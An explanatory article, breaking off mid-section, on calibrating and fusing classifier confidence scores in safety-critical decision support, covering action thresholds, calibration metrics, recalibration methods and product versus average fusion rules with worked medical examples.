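# Confidence measures for fused classifiers in safety-critical decision support, and how to report uncertainty to human operators

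## Fused classifiers and the operator who must act

A classifier is a program that assigns a case to one of several classes, such as tumour or no tumour for a scan, or friendly or hostile for a radar contact. Many decision-support systems run several classifiers on the same case, fuse their outputs into one verdict, and display it with a confidence score. An operator, such as a radiologist, pilot or sonar analyst, reads the display and decides what to do. The score matters most when the verdict is wrong. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of methods for neural networks, that an operator may not question a model that assigns 95% probability to the wrong class, but has the chance to step in if the model reports high uncertainty.

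Most of the evidence on such numbers comes from radiology, aviation, military identification and weather forecasting. Weather forecasting differs from the others because it doesn't involve a patient or an enemy, but forecasters have published probabilities for decades and find out the next day whether it rained.

### From a score to a probability

A classifier usually gives each class a score and outputs the class with the highest score as its label. These scores often lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. They can be used as probabilities only if they are calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the cases that score 0.8 for a class belong to it.

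Many classifier scores cannot be read as probabilities. A support vector machine outputs a distance from a dividing line, which has no upper limit. A naive Bayes classifier treats each symptom as separate evidence, so it counts the same evidence twice when two symptoms nearly always occur together. Its outputs are therefore too close to 0 or 1, as Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, but they tend to rank cases in the right order. Such a score is good enough for sorting a radiologist's worklist but misleading when shown as a percentage.

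Neural networks can also give high scores to wrong answers. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show two photographs that a network mislabelled as "typewriter keyboard" at 83% and "stone wall" at 88%. Two such errors are weak evidence of overconfidence, because even a perfectly calibrated network is wrong about one time in seven when it reports 85%. Only a count of errors over many cases can show whether a network is overconfident.

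Even a correct probability holds only for the population it came from. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, and it correctly gives one patient a 0.8 probability of illness, or odds of 4 to 1. In a clinic where one patient in ten is ill, the prior odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the same findings give odds of only 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31. Elkan proved the general formula for this correction, which assumes that findings have the same distribution among ill patients in both populations, and likewise among healthy patients.

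### Where the several outputs come from

Fusion combines several outputs into one. The simplest way to produce those outputs is to train one design several times on the same data, with different random starting points or different random subsets of the examples. The resulting models form an ensemble, and each model is a member. Members tend to agree when the data settle the answer and disagree when they don't. Gillis and Trappenberg rate ensembles of separately trained neural networks as the gold standard for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, though these ensembles require a lot of computing. But all members learn from the same examples. If those examples contain no patients with a rare form of the disease, no member will have learned to recognize it, and the members may well agree on a wrong answer.

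Developers can also combine models of different designs, such as a neural network and a set of decision trees. Their errors overlap less because each design relies on different simplifying assumptions. But the models still share the same inputs, so a blurred scan can impair all of them.

Feeding the models data from different sensors changes more. A radar and an infrared camera, or a mammogram and an ultrasound image, together carry information that neither has alone. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the simplest case, in which two classes overlap on one measurement. Retraining on that measurement cannot remove the overlap, but adding a second measurement separates the classes cleanly.

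### The threshold for acting

An operator who has a probability still needs a rule for using it. Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease, and suppose the only choices are to treat or not. Treating a healthy patient is a false alarm, with loss $c_{FP}$, and leaving an ill patient untreated is a miss, with loss $c_{FN}$. Each loss is measured relative to the right decision for that patient and need not be financial.

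If the operator treats, the expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, since the treatment is a mistake only if the patient is healthy. If the operator does not treat, the expected cost is $p\,c_{FN}$. Treating is cheaper when $(1-p)\,c_{FP} < p\,c_{FN}$, and rearranging gives the action threshold:

$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

When the two possible errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5 and it is right to act on the more likely class. Otherwise, it can be right to act as if the less likely class were true. Elkan describes a bank that declines a very large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. Medical thresholds range from far below 0.5 to far above it. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which a doctor may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious spot on the lung, where doctors want to be nearly certain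 of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the medical form of the same rule as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating an ill patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing $c_{FN}$ with B and $c_{FP}$ with H turns one formula into the other. The harm of a miss is then the difference in outcome between leaving an ill patient untreated and treating the same patient, so a miss does little harm if the treatment barely works, however severe the disease.

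Suppose three classifiers give a patient probabilities of disease of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Unneeded treatment would do four times as much harm as a missed case, which is plausible if the drug is toxic and the disease is slow enough to be caught at the next check-up. If the harm of a miss is 1, the threshold for treatment is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80.

| Probability of disease | Expected cost of treating | Expected cost of not treating | Cheaper choice |
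|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | 0.9 | treat |
| 0.8 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | 0.8 | a tie |
| 0.6 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.6 | do not treat |

All three classifiers give the label "disease", but they are split as widely as possible on what to do. The operator needs one fused probability, and the obvious methods give results on opposite sides of the 0.80 threshold: the plain average is slightly below it, while multiplying the probabilities and rescaling gives a result far above it. Which method is right depends on information that the three probabilities don't include, starting with whether the classifiers used the same evidence.

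The rule's most important assumption is that p really is a probability. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed cost threshold no longer guarantees any particular error rate when classifiers are overconfident. With a calibrated classifier, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains, a hospital knows how to move the threshold when the costs of the two errors change.

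The rule also assumes that no further test is available, and that the probability and the harm are separate quantities. Djulbegovic and colleagues show how the second assumption can fail. A patient who has had a blood clot may get another, which the drug is meant to prevent. If "disease" means the second clot, that clot is counted in both the probability and the harm. They propose treating the predisposition to clots as certain and asking whether the risk of a new clot exceeds the drug's harm divided by the proportion of clots it prevents. They suspect that such mix-ups help explain why doctors' actual thresholds differ so much from the calculated ones. They also note that not all patients give equal weight to a drug's harm and a disease's harm, and a classifier cannot determine those weights.

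### Three things called confidence

The percentage on the display is usually called the system's confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definition, in which a confidence of 80% means an estimated probability of 0.8 that this label is correct. Confidence applies to a single case, unlike accuracy, which is an average over many. It also applies to the label displayed, which is easy to overlook. A patient with a 0.3 probability of disease gets the label "healthy" with 70% confidence, and an operator who compares a threshold for treating disease with that 70%, instead of with the 0.3, is using the wrong number.

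In other fields, "confidence" refers to the evidence behind a probability. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, describes two urns of black and white balls. You have seen two draws from the first, one of them black, and a million draws from the second, half of them black. A probability of one half for black seems right for both urns, but it rests on far more evidence for the second. John Maynard Keynes distinguished the weight of evidence, meaning how much there is, from its balance, meaning which way it points. A fused probability of 0.5 could also hide whether the evidence is balanced because there is too little of it or because its parts conflict, a distinction drawn in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014).

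Climate scientists report both quantities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged it "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%, that 1983–2012 was the warmest thirty-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,400 years. It added "medium confidence", which describes the evidence. The US Defense Intelligence Agency uses similar language, so a military operator could read "high confidence" in an intelligence report and on a classifier's display on the same day, with the phrase referring to a different quantity in each.

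Researchers disagree about whether the weight of evidence should change a decision. A decision based on the action threshold uses only the probability, so two patients at 0.85 get the same treatment however much evidence supports each estimate. Hill thinks this is a mistake and proposes that the higher the stakes, the more support a belief needs before anyone relies on it. Under his proposal, a gambler making a small bet may use a probability of one half for both urns. For a large bet, the gambler uses a range for the thinly sampled urn, perhaps a quarter to three quarters, and a cautious gambler values the bet at the worst probability in that range. Many people prefer to bet on the well-sampled urn, but this is weaker support for Hill's proposal than it seems, because people facing unknown odds may suspect that whoever offers the bet knows more than they do. Some economists have explained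 similar choices this way. That suspicion is more reasonable when dealing with a bookmaker or an enemy submarine than when diagnosing a disease.

Operators also have their own "sense of knowing" when they make a decision. According to the leading theory, this feeling reflects the probability that the decision is right, but *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* describes the experimental support as mixed. People who feel surer are generally right more often, and *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* adds that individuals differ a good deal in how they report this feeling.

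An operator's confidence after seeing the display partly reflects the display, so it should be treated with caution as an independent check on the machine. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, 270 people guessed from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI system and another 40 alone, and stated their confidence in every answer. The system was right on 80% of its questions, and its average confidence was almost exactly that. Without its help, the participants were right about 64% of the time. Once they could see the system's confidence, their own average moved towards it. After the system was removed, their average stayed closer to the system's than it had been at the start, while their accuracy did not change. The shift was modest, and among participants who learned after each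 answer whether they had been right, the after-effect was too small to detect. Income guessing by online volunteers is also very different from work in a radar room.

"Confidence" can mean the stated probability that a label is right, the weight of evidence, or the operator's self-confidence. It is safer to use the word only for the stated probability and to call the other two by their full names.

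### Chance and ignorance

A probability of 0.6 can reflect two kinds of uncertainty, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate with heads and tails. Nobody can say how a fair coin will land, and studying more tosses will not help. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it remains even for the best possible model given the same inputs. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle it. That uncertainty is epistemic. It comes from not knowing the best model, and more data could reduce it. Thin evidence, in the sense of the two urns, mostly means high epistemic uncertainty.

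The distinction may not matter to an operator who must choose at once, and Bayesian statisticians often argue that it doesn't. It becomes useful when the operator can wait, refuse or find out more. Suppose the classifier that gave 0.6 was trained on few patients like this one. Then more training cases would help future patients, and a specialist who has seen many such patients might help this one today. If instead ill and healthy people look alike on this kind of scan, more scans of other patients won't help, and the sensible step is a different test.

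A different test would reduce the supposedly irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together, notes that measuring additional features changes the problem and can shrink aleatoric uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict it better than chance. "Aleatoric" therefore always means irreducible with the current inputs. Fusing a new sensor changes those inputs, but adding another ensemble member trained on the same scans does not.

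Researchers also disagree about where to draw the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A model that can fit only straight lines will make some error on a curved relationship, however much data it gets. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, report that some authors count this error as aleatoric, because more data cannot remove it, and others do not, because a better model could. They find that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict even more sharply. If training has ruled out all but two models, one certain that the patient is ill and the other certain that the patient is healthy, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum under definitions based on disagreement but close to zero under definitions based on how many models remain. A display that reads "epistemic uncertainty: low" therefore means little unless its makers state which definition they used.

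Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose starting from the decision. They measure uncertainty as the loss a person should expect even after choosing the best available action, and then ask how much new data would reduce it. Of the patient's three probabilities, 0.6 is the most uncertain by closeness to even odds, but 0.8 is the most uncertain by expected loss. The best action has an expected loss of 0.4 at a probability of 0.9, 0.6 at 0.6 and 0.8 at 0.8. With these losses, the operator has most to gain from another test when the probability is exactly at the threshold.

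## What it means for a confidence to be calibrated

Take a classifier that gives each patient a probability of disease. Let S be that probability, and let Y be 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. The classifier is calibrated if, for every value s that it gives,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = s$$

So 70% of the patients who get 0.7 must be ill, and likewise for every other value.

Testing calibration takes many cases, because a short run can mislead. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see 8 or more rainy days out of 15 about one time in three, so this result is only weak evidence that the forecaster's probabilities were too low.

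### Calibrated for which cases?

With three or more classes, calibration comes in several versions. The weakest requires only that 80% of the labels shown with 80% confidence are right, whatever those labels are, and likewise for every other confidence level. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, show that a classifier can meet this requirement even when its confidence is badly wrong for every patient. Suppose half the patients get the label "disease 1" and half get "disease 2", all with a confidence of 0.6. The first label is right for 20% of the patients who get it, and the second is right for everyone who gets it. Overall, 60% of the labels are right, so the classifier meets the requirement.

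Gupta and Ramdas therefore ask for top-label calibration, which takes the displayed label into account. Of the patients labelled "disease 1" with a confidence of 0.6, 60% must have disease 1. (Some papers use "top-label" for the weaker version, so the name doesn't show which one is meant.) Gupta and Ramdas tested a standard image network on ten classes of small photographs. Among cases with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence nearly matched accuracy, but one label was right about 20% of the time and another about 90%. Since an operator always sees the label along with the number, top-label calibration seems to be the minimum a display should meet.

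Top-label calibration covers only the winning class. Per-class calibration requires that among all patients given a cancer probability of 0.1, including those whose displayed label is something else, 10% have cancer. An operator who would act on even a low probability of cancer needs this version. Full calibration is stricter still and requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, gives an example that passes the top-label and per-class tests but is not fully calibrated. Cases given probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for three classes belong to them with frequencies of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The first class is twice as common as stated, but the per-class test misses this because other cases given 0.1 for that class never belong to it.

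*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that such failures could matter in safety-critical work, where an unlikely outcome may have severe consequences. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of cases needed to verify full calibration grows exponentially with the number of classes. A workable compromise is to check per-class calibration for the classes whose probabilities trigger an action.

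A classifier can also be calibrated overall but miscalibrated within groups of cases. Suppose 1,000 patients get a label with 80% confidence. The hospital scanned 900 of them on its main machine, and 82% of their labels are right. It scanned the other 100 on an older machine, and 62% of their labels are right. In total, 738 + 62 = 800 labels are correct, which matches the stated 80%, but anyone who works with the older machine should not rely on that figure. Developers can check calibration within each group they think of, as long as it has enough cases, but they cannot check every conceivable group. A classifier calibrated within every group that its inputs can define would have to give each patient the true probability that the label is right, given that patient's inputs.

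### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, developers sort cases into bins by stated probability, then plot each bin's average stated probability on the horizontal axis and its observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier's points lie close to the diagonal. For displayed confidences, a point below the diagonal means overconfidence.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

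$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_m - \bar{s}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of cases in bin m, N is the total number of cases, $\bar{s}_m$ is the bin's average stated probability, and $\bar{y}_m$ is the share of its cases that belong to the class. Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with 30 cases.

| Stated probability | Cases | Average stated | Observed share | Gap |
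|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.2 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| above 0.8 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The weighted average of the gaps is 0.187. If all 30 cases go into a single bin, the average stated probability is 0.42 and the observed share is 0.33, so the ECE falls to 0.086. The classifier is the same, but in the wider bin, probabilities that are too high cancel others that are too low.

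Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because chance produces gaps when a bin holds few cases. Ten cases at 0.8 from a perfectly calibrated classifier will show a gap of about 0.10 on average. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins and the number of cases. It also averages over confidence ranges that differ greatly in importance to an operator. If the action threshold is near 0.75, the bin with the gap of 0.48 matters far more than the others. Some developers also report the largest gap, but that gap can come from a bin with a single case.

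### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss need no bins because they are computed for each case separately. For two classes, the Brier score of a case is $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability of one class and $y$ is 1 if the case belongs to that class and 0 if it doesn't. Log loss is $-\ln$ of the probability given to the true class. Lower is better for both, and a classifier's score is the average over its cases. Some papers sum the Brier score over both classes, which doubles it. The three probabilities of disease from the earlier example, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, score as follows.

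| Stated probability of disease | Brier, patient ill | Brier, patient healthy | Log loss, patient ill | Log loss, patient healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that no other statement has a better expected score than the true probability. If 80% of such patients are ill, stating 0.8 gives an expected Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while 0.9 gives 0.17 and 0.6 gives 0.20. The absolute difference between p and y lacks this property. Stating 0.8 would give an expected score of 0.32 and stating 1 would give only 0.20, so using it as the score would reward exaggeration.

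The Brier score and log loss differ most on confident mistakes. When the confidence in a wrong answer rises from 99% to 99.9%, the Brier score barely changes (0.98 to 1.00), but log loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9. At 100%, log loss is infinite. In *CalArena*, a large comparison of recalibration methods, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score because infinite values are awkward to average. For a safety-critical display, the heavier penalty of log loss has some merit, since a wrong answer at 100% gives the operator no reason to look again.

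### Why calibration is not enough

A calibrated classifier can still be useless for telling high-risk cases from low-risk ones. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example in which half of all cases have a true risk of 0.9 and the other half a true risk of 0.1. A classifier that gives every case 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because half of the cases turn out positive. Its average Brier score is 0.25, whereas stating the true risks would score 0.09. The difference of 0.16 comes from information in the inputs that the classifier did not use.

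That loss matters for treatment. Suppose these cases are patients and, as before, unneeded treatment does 4 units of harm and a missed case does 1, so the threshold is 0.80. At a confidence of 0.5, nobody gets treatment, half the patients are missed cases, and the average harm is 0.5. An operator who knew the true risks would treat only the high-risk half. The average harm would then be 0.4 for those patients and 0.1 for the others, or 0.25 overall.

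Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split the expected loss of any classifier into three parts. For the Brier score, with E standing for the average over cases, the split is

$$E[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{E[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{E[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{E[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible uncertainty}}$$

S is again the stated probability, C is the frequency of illness among patients with the same S, and Q is the true probability of illness given all the inputs. If the classifier in the example gave everyone 0.7 instead of 0.5, miscalibration would be (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04, lost information would be 0.16 and irreducible uncertainty would be 0.09, for a total of 0.29.

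Recalibration can correct only the miscalibration. It would change every 0.7 to 0.5 and reduce the loss by 0.04, but it uses only the score, so it can't separate high-risk from low-risk patients who have the same score. Recovering the lost information requires a classifier that distinguishes them. The irreducible part of the loss is the aleatoric uncertainty, which only new inputs could lower.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado confirmed this pattern on simulated data, where they knew the true probabilities. Recalibration removed nearly all the miscalibration but left the lost information almost unchanged. A model that used both inputs instead of one lost much less information. With real patients nobody knows Q, so lost information is hard to measure, and a reliability diagram doesn't show it. This is a good reason to report a proper score next to any ECE. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*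 (2026), an audit of language models that grade other models' answers, uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures so that a constant, uninformative prediction cannot look strong.

### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration adds a correction to a finished classifier. Developers run the classifier on cases they did not use for training and fit a curve that turns its scores into probabilities matching the known outcomes. They then apply the curve to the scores of every new case. To test whether the correction helped, they need another set of cases that they used for neither training nor fitting.

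**Platt scaling** fits an S-shaped curve. John Platt devised it for support vector machines. The new probability is

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}}$$

where z is the score, a sets the steepness of the curve and b shifts it sideways. Developers choose the a and b that give the lowest log loss on the calibration cases. With few cases, the scores may happen to separate the ill from the healthy perfectly. Log loss then keeps falling as a grows, and the curve turns into a step from 0% to 100%. Platt's remedy was to aim slightly short of certainty. With ten ill patients in the set, the target for each is 11/12, or about 0.92, instead of 1.

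The S-curve can also fail when data is plentiful. If the scores are already probabilities, it tends to push them away from the middle. Silva Filho and colleagues show that this does little to correct an overconfident classifier and can make a calibrated one worse. The usual fix is to convert each probability to log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, before fitting the curve. Berta and colleagues found the log-odds version among the best methods for two classes, while fitting directly to probabilities made classifiers worse on their largest collection of two-class tasks.

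**Temperature scaling** is simpler and suits neural networks, which compute a raw score $z_k$ for each class before turning the scores into probabilities. It divides every raw score by the same number T, the temperature:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at temperature T = 1, and 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 at T = 2. The classes stay in the same order, so the predicted label and the accuracy don't change. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) applied temperature scaling to a 110-layer network that sorts photographs into 100 classes. With 5,000 calibration images, it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction with about 10,000 adjustable numbers raised the ECE to 25.5%, because it fitted chance patterns in the calibration set.

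Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it is fairly safe on small calibration sets, but the set must include some errors. If the classifier gets every calibration case right, log loss keeps falling as the temperature T approaches zero, which pushes every confidence toward 100%. This is a danger for safety-critical systems, whose classifiers are often accurate enough to make no errors in a few dozen cases. A single temperature also cannot correct a classifier that is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another.

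**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Developers sort the calibration cases by score and record each outcome as 0 or 1. Wherever a value is larger than the one after it, they replace both with their average, and they repeat this until the values never fall. Suppose five patients have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third outcomes are out of order, so each becomes 0.5, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Any later patient with a score of 0.7 is then given a 100% probability of disease, based on the outcomes of only two patients.

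Developers often cap recalibrated probabilities just short of 0 and 1, but this only reduces the problem. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recalibrated four models on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants, mostly using isotonic regression. In one random division of the data, the log loss of a logistic regression model improved from 0.73 to 0.55, while the other three models got worse. Over 100 random divisions, the average log loss of all four models got worse, with the logistic model's rising from 0.57 to 0.64. The Brier scores hardly changed, which suggests that a few extreme probabilities caused most of the increase in log loss. The logistic model's reversal also shows that a single test set can be misleading.

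In the widest comparison of recalibration methods, Berta and colleagues tested dozens of them on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and data set. The results support fitting a smooth curve with few parameters, or with strong limits on them. Smooth methods beat those that sort scores into bins, which did well on ECE but made the predictions worse as measured by the Brier score. On older kinds of two-class models, no method consistently improved on the original classifier, so it is worth checking for miscalibration before trying to correct it. A fused output needs its own check because averaging calibrated classifiers can produce a miscalibrated result.

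### How many cases a high confidence needs

High confidences are the hardest to verify because errors should be so rare. Suppose a system labels patients "healthy" with 99.9% confidence, and a hospital wants evidence that fewer than 0.1% of these labels are wrong. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no error in n independent cases would be $0.999^n$. This falls to 5% at

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

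Showing that an error rate is below 0.1% at 95% statistical confidence takes about 3,000 cases with no errors, or about 4,700 with one error. For an error rate below 1%, 299 error-free cases are enough, and for one below 5%, 59. Each case must have received the confidence being checked, and its correct answer must be known. With no errors, 300 such cases support a display that reads "above 99%" but are too few to support "99.9%".

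Enough test cases are harder to collect for rare classes. To show that a system misses fewer than 1% of patients with a disease, developers need 299 patients who have it, all of them detected. If one person in a thousand has the disease, they would have to screen about 299,000 people to find them. They can recruit patients from specialist clinics instead, but then they have to apply Elkan's correction for prevalence to the probabilities. Those patients may also be more severely ill than patients in an ordinary clinic, and so easier to detect.

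An overall ECE offers no protection here. If 10 cases out of 10,000 are off by 0.5, they add 0.0005 to it.

### When conditions change after deployment

A calibration check applies only to the kinds of cases it included, and later cases may differ because a hospital buys a new scanner or an enemy changes tactics. The right repair depends on what changed. If only the proportion of ill patients is different, Elkan's correction is enough. If the mix of patients is different but the same findings still imply the same risk, developers can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new patients. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* notes that this reweighting works only where the old data cover the new kinds of case. If the same findings now imply a different risk, reweighting old cases won't restore calibration, and developers need new cases with known outcomes.

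In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them under realistic changes, such as new mammography scanners, different tissue stains and chest X-rays from another source. Ensembles were better calibrated than single models both with and without these changes. Networks that started from large pretrained models were also better calibrated than networks trained from scratch.

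Roschewitz and colleagues found that the most effective repair for single models was to add pictures of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the calibration set, at about a tenth of its size. This improved calibration under changed conditions but often worsened it under the original ones. A likely explanation is that the textures lower the system's confidence on all inputs, which helps when accuracy has dropped but otherwise hurts. The textures often harmed ensembles, perhaps because averaging had already lowered the confidence. For ensembles, it worked better to apply temperature scaling to each member before averaging. Scaling the average afterwards gave better calibration under the original conditions but worse calibration under new ones, so the choice depends on which conditions developers are preparing for.

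Larger changes in the data can make recalibration useless or even harmful. *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data* (2025) followed predictions about drug compounds over time. Platt scaling and a relative of isotonic regression helped less the more the new compounds differed from the calibration compounds, and they did not help at all for some of the tests that changed most. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that when images are severely altered, recalibrated networks can be worse calibrated than the same networks without recalibration. This could happen if recalibration raised an underconfident network's confidence and its accuracy then fell.

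*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) describes several newer methods that try to adjust to changed conditions using new cases without labels. A hospital using these methods doesn't have to wait for outcomes, but each method depends on an assumption about what changed. Roschewitz and colleagues found that methods designed for changed conditions did not necessarily perform better than simpler ones. A hospital that replaces a scanner and wants to keep displaying "99%" still needs about 300 error-free cases from the new machine to support that figure.

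## Averaging, multiplying and learning to combine probabilities

The three classifiers in the running example gave one patient disease probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and treatment is the better choice above 0.80. Whether to treat this patient depends on the rule for combining the three probabilities.

A majority vote counts labels. All three classifiers favour "disease", so the vote is 3 to 0, and it would still be 3 to 0 if every probability were 0.51. The operator gets a label but no probability to compare with the threshold.

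An average, which statisticians call a linear pool, adds the three probabilities of disease and divides by three. The normalised geometric mean multiplies those three probabilities and takes the cube root, then does the same for the three probabilities of no disease. It then rescales the two results so that they add to 1. The normalised product is the same calculation without the cube roots.

| Rule | Disease | No disease | Fused probability of disease | Choice at a threshold of 0.80 |
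|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 votes | 0 votes | none | unclear |
| Average | 0.767 | 0.233 | 0.77 | do not treat |
| Geometric mean | 0.756 | 0.200 | 0.79 | do not treat |
| Product | 0.432 | 0.008 | 0.98 | treat |

When classifiers' scores are multiplied, a single zero rules out a class, however highly the other classifiers score it. *Decision Templates for Multiple Classifier Fusion* (Kuncheva, Bezdek and Duin, 2001) works through an example with five classifiers and three classes. Three of the classifiers rank the second class first, and it has the highest average score, 0.46 against 0.42 for the third class. But one classifier gives the third class a score of 1 and the other two classes 0. The products for the first two classes are therefore zero, and the third class wins with a product of 0.0032. If the products were rescaled to sum to 1, a display would show 100% confidence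 in the third class.

### Deriving the product rule

Despite the veto, multiplying is correct under certain conditions, which come out of a short derivation. Let $x_1, \dots, x_L$ be the findings that L classifiers use, one set each. Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{ill} \mid x_1,\dots,x_L) \propto P(\text{ill})\,P(x_1,\dots,x_L \mid \text{ill})$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The same formula applies to "healthy", and rescaling the two results to add up to 1 gives the probabilities. P(ill) is the prior, the share of such patients who are ill, whatever their findings.

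Now assume conditional independence: among ill patients, one set of findings tells nothing about another, and likewise among healthy patients. The last factor then splits into a product of separate terms, $P(x_i \mid \text{ill})$. A classifier reports the reverse, $P(\text{ill} \mid x_i)$, but a second use of Bayes' theorem converts one into the other:

$$P(x_i \mid \text{ill}) = \frac{P(\text{ill} \mid x_i)\,P(x_i)}{P(\text{ill})}$$

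$P(x_i)$ is the same for ill and healthy patients, so it disappears in the rescaling. Substituting the rest leaves L divisions by the prior and one multiplication by it:

$$P(\text{ill} \mid x_1,\dots,x_L) \propto \frac{\prod_{i} P(\text{ill} \mid x_i)}{P(\text{ill})^{L-1}}$$

Dividing by the prior is necessary because each classifier's probability already includes it. Multiplying three of these probabilities counts the prior three times, and dividing by it twice leaves it counted once. Kuncheva and colleagues give the same formula and add that each classifier must report the true probability for its own findings.

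The fused probability depends strongly on the prior. The three classifiers' outputs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 correspond to odds of 9 to 1, 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, which multiply to 54 to 1. This product must be divided by the square of the prior odds. With a prior of 0.5, the prior odds are 1, so the division changes nothing and the fused probability is 0.98. In a specialist clinic where 90% of patients are ill, the prior odds are 9 and the fused odds are 54/81, a probability of only 0.40. There, an output of 0.9 adds no evidence because it equals the prior, while 0.8 and 0.6 are evidence against the disease. Where 10% of patients are ill, the same three outputs give a fused probability of more than 0.999. A program that omits the division gives 0.98 in all three settings.

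Trick, Koert and colleagues (2019), in *Multimodal Uncertainty Reduction for Intention Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, multiplied the probabilities from four classifiers for a robot arm that helps a person prepare food. The classifiers estimated which of nine requests the person was making, using speech, gestures, gaze and the objects on the table. Alone, they were right in 59% to 86% of the 90 test cases, while the fused system was right in 94%. The researchers preferred multiplying because an average is never more certain than its most certain source. The product also became less certain when the sources conflicted, mostly over requests for a tomato or a bread roll, which the single classifiers often confused.

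The robot's designers assumed equal priors and conditional independence, and all the test cases came from one person. They measured accuracy and how concentrated the fused probabilities were, but these measures don't show whether predictions with a fused probability of 98% were correct 98% of the time.

### When each answer is right

The average of 0.77 is right if one of the three classifiers is the correct model for this patient, each is equally likely to be that one, and the other two add no information. An ensemble trained on a single data set comes close to meeting these conditions, because several models often fit the data about equally well.

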